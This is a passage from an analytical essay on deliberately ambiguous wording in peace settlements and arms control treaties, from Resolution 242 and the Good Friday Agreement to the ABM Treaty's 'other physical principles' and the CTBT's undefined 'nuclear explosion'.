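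Dajani argues in *Forty Years Without Resolve* that the mediation the Council set up was too weak for its task. He also argues that the ambiguity made it unclear what a government had agreed to when it "accepted" the resolution.

The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel refers to Resolution 242 but replaces its vague withdrawal clause with a precise one. Israel agreed to withdraw "all of its armed forces and civilians" from Sinai behind the international boundary between Egypt and the former British mandate of Palestine. It completed the withdrawal in 1982.

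Governments and lawyers disagreed about what Israel's withdrawal from Sinai meant for the other territories. Some considered it a precedent for full withdrawal everywhere. Others argued that Israel had now done what the resolution required, since Sinai was by far the largest of the territories. Lapidoth rejects both claims because the resolution does not specify the extent of withdrawal. Rosenne notes that the Camp David Accords, the 1978 framework for the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty, extended the Egyptian model to other neighbours only "as appropriate". Sinai was an easier case because it already had an international boundary, while the West Bank had only an armistice line.

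The Palestinians had a different objection, that the resolution mentions "the refugee problem" but never names them. At the meeting of 22 November, the Syrian delegate complained that the people most directly concerned were "totally absent from the picture". The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) did not accept Resolution 242 until 1988. Adding the definite article would not have fixed this omission, because a complete withdrawal in 1967 would have returned the West Bank to Jordan and Gaza to Egyptian administration.

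In the Oslo Accords of 1993 and 1995, Israel and the PLO agreed that their negotiations should lead to the implementation of Resolutions 242 and 338. McHugo concludes that Resolution 242 now binds both of them by agreement. But they left borders to later talks, so they were committed to a text that they still interpreted differently. Those talks produced no final settlement.

The Security Council made its position clearer in Resolution 2334 of December 2016, which stated that it would not recognize any changes to the lines of 4 June 1967 unless the parties agreed to them through negotiations. Fourteen members voted in favour and the United States abstained. The position is close to what India had said before the vote on Resolution 242. Under the approach the ICJ took in its Kosovo opinion, Resolution 2334 is relevant to interpreting Resolution 242, though it cannot prove what the Council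 intended in 1967.

The ICJ has cited Resolution 242 without deciding what the missing article means. Lynk points out that in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, the Court cited the resolution's preamble on acquiring territory by war and held that "all these territories (including East Jerusalem) remain occupied territories". He infers that Israel has no lawful claim to any of them. His inference is reasonable on sovereignty, but the Court did not rule that Resolution 242 required Israel to leave by a certain date or without a peace agreement.

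In July 2024 the Court went much further, advising by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza was unlawful and that Israel must end it as rapidly as possible. The majority relied on the ban on acquiring territory by force and on the Palestinians' right to self-determination, and did not need to interpret the withdrawal clause. Three judges in the minority, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu, objected that Resolution 242 tied withdrawal to Israel's right to live in security.

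If the majority is right, general law now requires Israel to withdraw from the Palestinian areas, as the wording "all the territories" would have, and to do so without waiting for a peace treaty. But the opinion is not binding and did not cover the Golan Heights, and Israel rejected it.

### What the ambiguity made possible

The open wording made a unanimous vote possible. Brown thought the resolution could not have passed with "the" or "all" in it, and the Soviet Union and India would have been very unlikely to vote for "some". The resolution gave Egypt, Jordan and Israel a text that each could accept, and every later round of Arab–Israeli diplomacy referred to it. The wording is harder to credit with the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, because another war and President Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem had happened by then, and the two governments wrote their own precise withdrawal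 clause.

The resolution left open how much of the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights Israel had to give up, and delay favoured Israel because it held the land. Israeli settlers had begun to move into the occupied territories before the vote, as the Syrian delegate told the Council. In Lynk's view, the most lasting effect of the ambiguity was that Israel could claim to comply while it continued to settle the disputed territory.

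Vague wording can help a government sell an agreement at home, but Dajani argues that in Resolution 242 it encouraged hard bargaining and denied leaders on both sides the political cover they needed for compromise. A leader who gives up land or a claim to it can blame a clear resolution, but has to defend the same concession as a personal choice if the text allows for a better deal.

Lynk doubts, however, that ambiguity explains the failure to reach a wider peace. In the 1970s and 1980s the Council adopted plainly worded resolutions on Jerusalem, the settlements and the Golan Heights, and Israel evaded or defied them with few consequences. In 1981, for example, the Council unanimously declared Israel's extension of its law to the Golan Heights "null and void", and Israel still applies its law there. Clear wording in Resolution 242 might have had as little effect. The comparison is imperfect,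 though, because the later resolutions condemned Israel and offered it nothing, while Resolution 242 offered peace and recognition in exchange for land.

Nobody can know what would have happened if Caradon had insisted on "all". The United States might have vetoed the draft, or Israel might have refused to deal with Jarring. The United States might also have given way, since it had come close to accepting the pre-war lines in July. But the July compromise failed mainly because Arab governments would not acknowledge Israel, and a clearer withdrawal clause would not have removed that obstacle.

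A text could also have called for a return to the pre-war lines with small changes by mutual consent. Caradon's later statements and India's speech suggest that Britain and India could have accepted this. Israel probably would not have. In his note complaining about a formula for restoring the map of 4 June, Eban wrote that Israel would not reconstruct that map "at any time or in any circumstances".

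## Do deliberately ambiguous deals hold?

Resolution 242 is only one case, and we can't test how different wording would have worked. Five other settlements with deliberately open terms allow a comparison. Three have lasted for decades: a 1972 communiqué between the United States and China, the water terms of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, and the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland. Security Council Resolution 1441 of 2002, on weapons inspections in Iraq, was followed by war in less than five months. The most recent is Resolution 2803 of November 2025, on Gaza.

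Coakley (2010), in *Implementation Issues and the Pursuit of a Settlement in Northern Ireland*, offers two tests of whether a deal "holds". The demanding test requires the parties to carry out the central provisions in full and the arrangements to last. The modest test requires them only to carry out enough to avoid going back to war. A deal can fail the demanding test for years while passing the modest one.

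### "Acknowledges" in the Shanghai Communiqué

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognized the government in Taiwan as the government of all China and had a defence treaty with it. The two sides could not agree on Taiwan, so each stated its own position in the joint communiqué. In its passage, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believe there is one China and Taiwan is part of it, and says that it does not challenge that position.

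To acknowledge a view can mean to take note of it or to admit that it is correct. American governments have held to the first meaning and taken no position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. Beijing treats the sentence as an American commitment to the principle that Taiwan belongs to China. The disagreement widened in 1979, when the two countries established diplomatic relations. The English text of that year's communiqué kept "acknowledges", but the Chinese text replaced *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware", with *chengren*, which can also mean "recognizes". American officials told Congress they considered the English text binding.

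Neither the United States nor China has had to apply the ambiguous word. They could exchange ambassadors, trade and work together against the Soviet Union without deciding who owned Taiwan. Their quarrels have been about conduct, especially American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1982 the United States said it intended to reduce these sales gradually but gave no end date, and in December 2025 it announced a package worth about $11 billion.

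The communiqué has survived large changes in circumstances. In 1972 the governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent one China, so the American sentence accurately described their official positions. Taiwan has since become a democracy, and its present government rejects Beijing's claim. China has also become far stronger.

The communiqué may have survived more because of military caution than because of its wording. The United States has generally declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump about this in May 2026, and Trump told reporters that he had answered, "I do not talk about that." Uncertainty about the American response gives Beijing a reason not to attack and Taipei a reason not to declare independence, and as long as neither does so, nobody has to settle what "acknowledges" meant.

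### Israel, Jordan and the drought of 1999

Jordan entered peace talks with Israel wanting its water rights recognized, because heavy Israeli use had reduced its share of the Jordan River. According to Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, Israel resisted because its negotiators expected endless argument over how to weigh geography, past use and need, and feared that Jordan would ask for more as its needs grew. Israel wanted a list of sources and quantities instead.

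The negotiators settled on the phrase "rightful allocation", which gave Jordan a word that sounded like "rights" and gave Israel an allocation defined by what the two sides wrote down. They were also vague about the source of the water. Jordan considered itself entitled to a share of the Sea of Galilee, but Israel denied that Jordan bordered the lake. The treaty therefore never names the lake, although some of Jordan's water comes from it. Instead, the treaty refers to the Jordan River "directly upstream from Deganya gates", and the negotiators deliberately left the meaning of "Jordan River" unclear.

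Neither phrase prevented engineers from delivering water, because the annex to the *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty* sets out the main quantities. Each summer, for example, Israel may pump 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River and must transfer 20 million from the Jordan River to Jordan.

The annex is much less precise about a further 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year. The two countries "shall cooperate in finding sources" for it, and a joint committee had one year to draw up a plan. *What constitutes an equitable water share?* (Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues, 2019) points out that the clause does not specify who pays. This omission helped both governments get the treaty ratified, but then caused what the paper calls a "mini-crisis" over sources and funding. Israel agreed to supply 25 million cubic metres a year for three years, until a desalination plant could take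 over. In 2019 Jordan was still receiving 25 million, half the amount mentioned in the treaty.

The annex also has no drought clause. On the Yarmouk, Israel takes a fixed amount and Jordan gets the rest, so Jordan bears most of the risk of a dry year. The transfers from Israel to Jordan are a fixed amount, so on a literal reading Israel bears the risk for those.

Both countries had to face this gap in the winter of 1998–99, when Israel received only 40 percent of its normal rain. *Israeli drought cuts off Jordan's water supply* (Cockburn, 1999) reported that Israel offered 40 percent of the 45 million cubic metres of water it owed that year, or 18 million. Jordan insisted on the full amount. King Abdullah had taken the throne only a few weeks earlier and needed to show that he could manage the shortage.

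The dispute lasted about five weeks. JTA (1999), a Jewish news agency, reported on 23 April that the two governments had settled it after two weeks of meetings, without announcing any figures. According to Talozi and colleagues, the joint committee worked out temporary terms that changed both sides' allocations. Keeping the figures secret probably helped, since neither government had to tell its farmers exactly what it had conceded.

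Itay Fischhendler, a geographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds that some of the treaty's open terms let each government present it differently at home, while others let them adjust deliveries in a crisis without renegotiating (*Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, 2008). The settlement of April 1999 fits this account.

Fischhendler is more pessimistic in his companion article, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008). He argues that when politics and rainfall are both unstable, the parties stop treating an unclear clause as a matter of dividing water and connect it to larger questions, which makes it much harder to clarify. A disagreement can also stay manageable for some time, then pass a threshold and turn into a conflict very quickly. If he is right, a government cannot assume that an ambiguity is safe because earlier disputes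 about it were mild.

### Decommissioning in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 was meant to end three decades of conflict between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The two sides would govern together, and Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could hold ministries. The IRA was supposed to give up its weapons (decommissioning). The hardest question was whether it had to do so before Sinn Féin could take office.

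*Decommissioning*, an undated draft from the Northern Ireland talks, would have committed all participants to work to get rid of paramilitary weapons within a fixed period, "beginning as soon as the agreement comes into force". The final text, in the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, omits that starting point. The parties promise "to use any influence they may have" to achieve decommissioning within two years of the referendums on the agreement, and "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

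Unionists took the disarmament clause to mean that Sinn Féin could not enter government until the IRA had at least begun to disarm. Republicans replied that Sinn Féin had no formal link with the IRA, so it could promise only to try. The phrase "in the context of" could also mean that disarmament would follow the rest of the settlement. The two-year deadline was precise, but no signatory had promised to achieve disarmament.

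The British government encouraged both readings. Dixon's *Creatively Ambiguous* quotes its title phrase from Jonathan Powell, Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, who acknowledged that republicans could be told decommissioning was not required while unionists heard that it was essential. Blair also gave the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, a letter outside the agreement suggesting that disarmament would begin within months. Opinion polls before the referendum suggested that most Protestants and most Catholics expected decommissioning to come before Sinn Féin took office or IRA prisoners went free.

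The open wording caused trouble almost at once, when the parties had to form a government. After the June 1998 election, Trimble refused to form one with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept its weapons, according to *Disarmament*, an entry in the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database. George Mitchell, a former American senator who had chaired the talks, returned in 1999 to break the deadlock. He proposed a sequence of steps, which the agreement lacked. On a single day, Britain would transfer power, the new executive would meet, and the paramilitary groups would then appoint representatives to discuss their weapons. The government took office in December 1999.

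Mitchell's sequence covered only the first day. The IRA had not begun to disarm by February 2000, so Britain suspended the new institutions for more than three months. The two-year deadline for disarmament passed in May. The IRA put its weapons out of use in stages between 2001 and 2005. The power-sharing government collapsed again in October 2002 and did not return until 2007. The agreement failed Coakley's demanding test for nine years but met the modest one, since large-scale violence did not resume.

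Scholars disagree about how to judge that record. In *Cooking the Fudge*, the political scientist David Mitchell (2009) concludes that constructive ambiguity helped political progress but did not help relations between the two communities. He also finds that the parties responded to the agreement's ambiguities with ambiguous strategies of their own.

Dixon is harsher. He accepts that negotiators had reason to think ambiguity necessary, but argues that Blair deceived unionist voters and did nothing to repair the damage when they found out. Trimble's party lost its lead among unionists to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had rejected the agreement, and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate nationalist party. In *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland* (2005), Dingley calls the agreement a surrender to terrorism, but he published this before the IRA had finished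 disarming.

Dixon's evidence supports criticizing ambiguity that misleads voters, but not rejecting all ambiguity. Negotiators can knowingly accept a phrase that each side reads differently, but voters who are privately assured of one meaning have not accepted the ambiguity. When the assurance proves false, they are likely to punish the politicians who repeated it. In Northern Ireland, those politicians were the moderates on whom the agreement depended.

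### "Serious consequences" for Iraq

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" with its disarmament obligations and sent weapons inspectors back. If they reported obstruction, the Council would convene immediately "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled earlier warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences".

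France and Russia would not accept an early American draft that authorized member states to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual formula for force. But the final text did not state that force required another resolution either, so whether it did depended on how the word "consider" was read.

Britain and the United States argued that the Council had to hold a discussion but not take a decision. In their view, Iraq's violations revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. France, Russia and China declared on the day of the vote that the resolution excluded any "automaticity" in the use of force, and maintained that only the Council could decide what would follow. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that the text contained no "hidden triggers" but added that it did not prevent any state from acting to enforce UN resolutions.

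The test came within weeks, because the inspectors had to report early in 2003. Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a second resolution in February, could not find the votes, and gave up in March. American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had advised on 7 March that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, but that a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions gave sufficient authority. In 2010 a Dutch government inquiry rejected that reading.

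In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004), the international lawyer Michael Byers argues that the ambiguity of Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq was intentional and had some value even though it did not prevent the war. The American and British governments could defend the invasion by relying on old Council resolutions, without resting their case on a new general right to attack states that might become dangerous. The dispute was about what the Council had authorized, so the underlying rules on force came under less pressure.

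That benefit was to the legal system, not to the parties' stated aims. The resolution did get inspectors into Iraq, which the clearer American draft might not have done if France or Russia had vetoed it. It also gave the governments that invaded a legal argument they would not have had under a text requiring a further decision. Such a text probably would not have stopped the United States, but it would have made it much harder for Goldsmith to write his second opinion and for Britain to take part.

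### A "credible pathway" in Gaza

UN Security Council Resolution 2803 endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023. Thirteen Council members voted for it on 17 November 2025, and Russia and China abstained. It authorized an international force in Gaza and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee reconstruction. Both mandates run until the end of 2027.

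Arab governments wanted a commitment to a Palestinian state, and Israel's government opposed one. Under the resolution, once the Palestinian Authority has "faithfully" carried out reforms and Gaza's redevelopment "has advanced", conditions "may finally be in place" for "a credible pathway to Palestinian self-determination and statehood". Supporters could point to the word "statehood". Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told his cabinet the day before the vote that he still opposed a Palestinian state. The resolution's wording is compatible with his position because it does not promise a state or specify who judges the reforms.

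The meaning of the wording on weapons had to be settled sooner. Trump's plan, which the Council annexed to the resolution, uses the phrase "placing weapons permanently beyond use through an agreed process of decommissioning", language familiar from Northern Ireland. Israel was to withdraw according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization", which its military, the new force, the guarantors and the United States would agree on later. Hamas was not included in those talks, and it rejected the resolution.

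In December 2025 a senior Hamas official, Bassem Naim, suggested "freezing or storing" the group's weapons, while Israel insisted that Hamas give them up. The United States announced the plan's second phase, including demilitarization, on 14 January 2026, before the two sides had settled this disagreement. At the time, Israeli forces held more than half of Gaza, and their chief of staff had called the line they occupied "a new border line". As with Resolution 242, the side holding the land had less to lose from delay.

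### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions that might make an ambiguous deal more likely to last: the parties do not have to apply the open term soon, an institution can settle disputes about it, both sides gain from the deal in the meantime, and the balance of power between them stays fairly stable.

| Settlement | Term applied soon? | Body for disputes | Gains in the meantime | Balance of power |
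|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Communiqué | No | None | Large for both | Shifted greatly towards China |
| Israel–Jordan water terms | Some terms | Joint committee with equal membership | Large for both | Fairly stable up to 1999 |
| Good Friday Agreement | Yes | Commission for weapons only | Large but uneven | Shifted towards less moderate parties |
| Resolution 1441 | Yes | Divided Security Council | Small | American forces massed near Iraq |
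| Resolution 2803, early months | Yes, on weapons | Board chaired by Trump | Ceasefire, with unequal control of land | Israel held over half of Gaza |

How soon an ambiguous term must be applied predicts trouble better than it predicts whether the deal will collapse. The best evidence comes from comparing two terms in the water treaty, since the same governments signed both and faced the same weather. Nobody had to derive a quantity from "rightful allocation", because the annex listed the quantities. The clause on 50 million cubic metres required an actual quantity of water, and it led to a dispute within a few years. But the treaty survived, and so did the Good Friday Agreement, whose open term caused a crisis within months. A long delay does not make an ambiguous deal safe, either. China and the United States have put off the question of Taiwan for more than fifty years, and a war over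 it would now be far more destructive than in 1972.

**A body to settle disputes** is neither necessary nor sufficient for an ambiguous deal to hold. The Shanghai Communiqué set up none and has lasted the longest of these deals. Resolution 1441 sent disputes to the Security Council, the most powerful body in the UN system, but the Council's own members disagreed about whether it had to decide anything.

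The scope of the body's authority seems to matter more than its existence. Israel and Jordan's committee has three members from each country and no casting vote, so it could not impose an answer in 1999, but it could negotiate over the issue in dispute, how much water to send. Northern Ireland's commission on decommissioning could verify that the IRA had destroyed its weapons, but it could not rule on whether Sinn Féin could enter government before the IRA had done so, and the parties needed an outside mediator for that question.

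The cases best fit the explanation that ambiguous deals hold when the parties **gain from them in the meantime**. Israel would have risked its peace with Jordan by insisting on its proposed cut. In Northern Ireland, most parties wanted to protect a ceasefire, republicans wanted their prisoners released, and Trimble's party wanted a local government. The American government saw continued inspections in Iraq as a disadvantage, because it had troops waiting in the Gulf and did not expect inspections to work.

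It would be circular to infer that the parties gained from a deal just because it survived. The ceasefire, the prisoner releases and the water deliveries were at least visible before anyone knew whether the deals would last. They also did not prevent every breakdown. Northern Ireland's government collapsed in 2002 after its parties had enjoyed four years of benefits.

**A stable balance of power** is the weakest of the four. No pair in the table has seen a larger shift than China and the United States, and their communiqué is still in use. In Northern Ireland, power moved to the parties least inclined to compromise, which restored the government in 2007 and ran it together. They may have found this easier because no rival could accuse them of weakness. A shift in power probably matters most when it allows one side to impose its reading alone. The United States could do that in Iraq. Israel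 could have done it in 1999, since it controlled the pumps, but doing so would have caused a crisis with its closest Arab partner.

In the earlier bargaining example, open wording was worthwhile if the chance of a dispute, multiplied by the harm it would do, was low enough. Delay and a useful committee reduce the chance that a disagreement becomes serious, and gains in the meantime give both sides a reason to settle it. But the example treated the harm as fixed, while Fischhendler's threshold suggests that it can jump, and that negotiators may not know how large it is until it has.

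### Limits of the evidence

Five cases are too few to test four conditions properly, especially when the conditions overlap. Resolution 1441 fell short on nearly all of them, so it cannot show which one mattered. The evidence here on Resolution 2803 ends in January 2026, so it shows how soon an open term can cause a dispute but not how the dispute ended.

The cases are also well known because their wording caused arguments. Researchers rarely study ambiguous clauses that never mattered, which makes ambiguity look more dangerous than it is. Talks that broke down because somebody insisted on clear wording leave no treaty to study, which hides one of the drawbacks of precision. Statistical studies of many agreements can reduce these problems, but they have to measure wording more crudely.

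In every case, factors other than the wording could also explain the outcome. Coakley cites a study of 41 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. The factors it links to lasting settlements include a long conflict, relatively low intensity, a democratic tradition and outside enforcement. Northern Ireland had most of these advantages by 1998. An earlier power-sharing agreement there, signed at Sunningdale in 1973, collapsed within six months. The violence was worse then, and the paramilitary groups had no part in the deal. The different outcomes may have little to do with how either agreement was worded.

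No one knows what clear wording would have done, either. The discarded drafts are the closest thing to evidence, since they show that negotiators had a clearer text available and did not adopt it. If the final Good Friday text had required decommissioning to begin at once, Sinn Féin might have walked out, or the IRA might have disarmed years earlier and spared Trimble's party its losses.

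## What happens when arms control treaties leave key terms undefined?

Unlike the parties in Northern Ireland, who argued about existing weapons, arms control negotiators often have to limit weapons that nobody has built yet. One side may already be designing a weapon that a clear definition would ban. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union did not define "heavy" missiles or missile defences based on "other physical principles". The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban did not define "nuclear explosion". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, set exact limits on ships and guns.

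### "Heavy" missiles

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. It came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones. The rule mattered more to the Americans, because the Soviet Union had far more heavy missiles, which can carry more warheads.

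The agreement defines neither word. The Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes three kinds of accompanying statements: agreed statements, which the heads of delegation initialled; common understandings, which one side proposed and the other confirmed; and unilateral statements, which one side made on its own.

The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of their missile silos "significantly". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, said this meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed it. They reached no such understanding on the missiles themselves. The American delegation said it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. In the same statement, it regretted that the Soviet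 delegation had been unwilling to agree on a definition.

The largest light missile in 1972 was the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet Union was already developing a replacement, the SS-19, which probably explains why its negotiators refused the American definition. The SS-19 was about 50 percent larger by volume and carried up to six warheads. When the Soviet Union began putting it into rebuilt SS-11 silos in the mid-1970s, American critics called this a violation. It was one under the American definition, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition.

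Even the agreed figure of 15 percent for silos left open whether a side could increase both diameter and depth. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), and deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the increase to 52 percent. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the increase in volume to 32 percent and let each side choose which dimension to change.

SALT II also defined a "heavy" ICBM as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver) exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when they signed. That was the SS-19, the missile that had caused the dispute, so the definition was exact but still allowed it. By then the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-19 in large numbers, so it was too late to insist on a stricter definition.

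The SALT II negotiators took more care with their side statements in 1979. The text kept by FAS shows that President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreed statements and common understandings as well as the treaty. The United States never ratified SALT II. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and withdrew that promise in 1986.

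### "Other physical principles"

The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement. It allowed each side only a few defences against long-range missiles. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V forbids developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

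The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might one day replace interceptors and radars, and they addressed this in Agreed Statement D. It made specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" subject to discussion and agreement. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organization, the talks were to take place in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body. The statement does not make clear whether a government could test such a system before the talks produced a result.

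In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, suggested on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the testing and development of systems based on new physical principles. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, pointed out to McFarlane the next day in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the government had until then told Congress and its allies the opposite.

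Under the narrow reading, "currently" shows that the list in Article II only describes the technology of 1972. Article V therefore bans testing a laser in space just as it bans testing an interceptor there. Agreed Statement D only prevents either side from deploying lasers at the few fixed land sites where the treaty allowed defences.

Under the broad reading, the list in Article II is the definition, so the treaty's main text does not cover new technologies. Only Agreed Statement D covers them, and it provides for talks once such systems "are created". Supporters argued that developing and testing must therefore be allowed, since nobody can create a weapon without them, and that the negotiators would not have needed the statement if Article II already covered future systems. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, also argued from the classified negotiating record that the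 Soviet Union had never agreed to the narrow reading, so that reading could not bind the United States either.

The narrow reading fits the text better. The stated purpose of Agreed Statement D is to ensure that neither side deploys ABM systems except where the treaty allows them. If the treaty did not cover lasers at all, that obligation would not apply to them, and nothing would clearly prevent a government from deploying them during the talks. The broad reading also suited the government that proposed it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defends that reading, acknowledges that the most essential projects of the Strategic Defense Initiative could not go ahead under the narrow one.

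The Soviet Union and many American allies and members of Congress rejected the broad reading. Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep its programme within the narrow one.

In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, published a detailed review of how the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty should be interpreted. He concluded that a later president could not adopt a different reading alone, because the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate in 1972 and the Senate had consented to the treaty as officials explained it. Congress then limited spending on missile defence tests to those that fitted the narrow reading. In 1988 the Senate approved another arms treaty on the condition that the United States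 interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the 1972 treaty in 1993.

Even with one agreed reading of the treaty, engineers would not have known which tests were legal. In a 1987 conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the American negotiators, agreed that the argument over broad and narrow readings was not the central issue. Rhinelander thought the central issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed a solution with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, in which the two sides would list the new technologies and set a capability threshold for each. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, at three million watt-metres squared (power multiplied by antenna area).

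Without such thresholds, officials could stretch the categories, and some wanted an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation". An internal memo later published by the State Department describes an argument for treating a launcher as a new kind of component because it carried a sensor based on other physical principles, but points out that putting the sensor on the launcher was "merely a convenience".

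The ABM Treaty did not say exactly when a defence against shorter-range missiles became an ABM system. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on a distinction based on speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second, as long as nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each country would still decide for itself whether its system complied. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

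### "Nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) but does not define an explosion. The negotiators took the phrase from the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. "Any other nuclear explosion" covers blasts for supposedly peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.

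The negotiators disagreed mainly about very small tests. In a hydronuclear experiment, chemical explosives compress nuclear material just enough to start a brief, self-sustaining chain reaction. A subcritical experiment also uses chemical explosives but does not start such a reaction. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States, Britain, France and Russia wanted to keep some low-yield tests. China feared that it lacked the technology for them and proposed banning any nuclear weapon test "which releases nuclear energy".

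In 1995 the Pentagon was still urging that the treaty allow tests of up to 500 tons of TNT equivalent. France, facing public anger over its tests in the Pacific, gave up its demand for a threshold on 10 August. The next day, as the Acronym Institute records, President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

Early in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the US government decided that a technical definition of what the treaty bans was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to its own analysis, reproduced in FAS's *Article I*. Under that analysis, the ban covers only explosions, not every release of nuclear energy, and activities such as computer modelling, reactor experiments and subcritical experiments remain legal. *Article I* also notes that negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because "preparations"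 would have been too hard to define. Evans, in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, considers the freedom to carry out subcritical and simulated tests a gap in the treaty.

"Zero yield" therefore still allows some release of nuclear energy. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that the negotiators agreed to ban any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", wording that appears in US State Department fact sheets but not in the treaty. A briefing paper by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, says more simply that hydronuclear tests would break the ban because they release energy, but some permitted experiments release energy too. In December 2022 an American laser laboratory released about 3 megajoules from a pellet of fusion fuel, roughly the energy of 0.75 kilograms of TNT. The United States has maintained since 1975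 that contained fusion experiments of this kind are not nuclear explosions. A hydronuclear test could be illegal even if it released less energy than this.

Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT share the chain-reaction reading. Their public statements are consistent with this, but may not show how each state applies the rule at its own test site, because a government that tested in secret would have little reason to announce a looser reading.

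### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near its old test site at Lop Nur. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the claim groundless but did not argue that the treaty allows small tests, so the two governments disagree about what happened rather than about what the treaty means.

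The evidence is mainly two tiny seismic signals, 12 seconds apart, from a monitoring station in Kazakhstan. The treaty organization's network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and its head, Robert Floyd, said the events were far too small for the data to reveal their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, adds that the Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated their size at 3 to 15 tonnes and could not rule out small earthquakes.

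Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, takes the accusation more seriously. Detonating a bomb in a large underground cavern can make its seismic signal at least 20 to 40 times weaker. An apparent yield of 10 tons would then mean a real yield of 200 to 400 tons, more than he would expect from a permitted experiment. He suggests that the second signal came from the cavern collapsing. The calculation is reasonable if China used a cavern, but it is not evidence that China did. Rombach also places the event beneath the test site, whereas Floyd's coordinates put it more than 100 kilometres away. According to NORSAR, only one station recorded the signals, so the location is uncertain. Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

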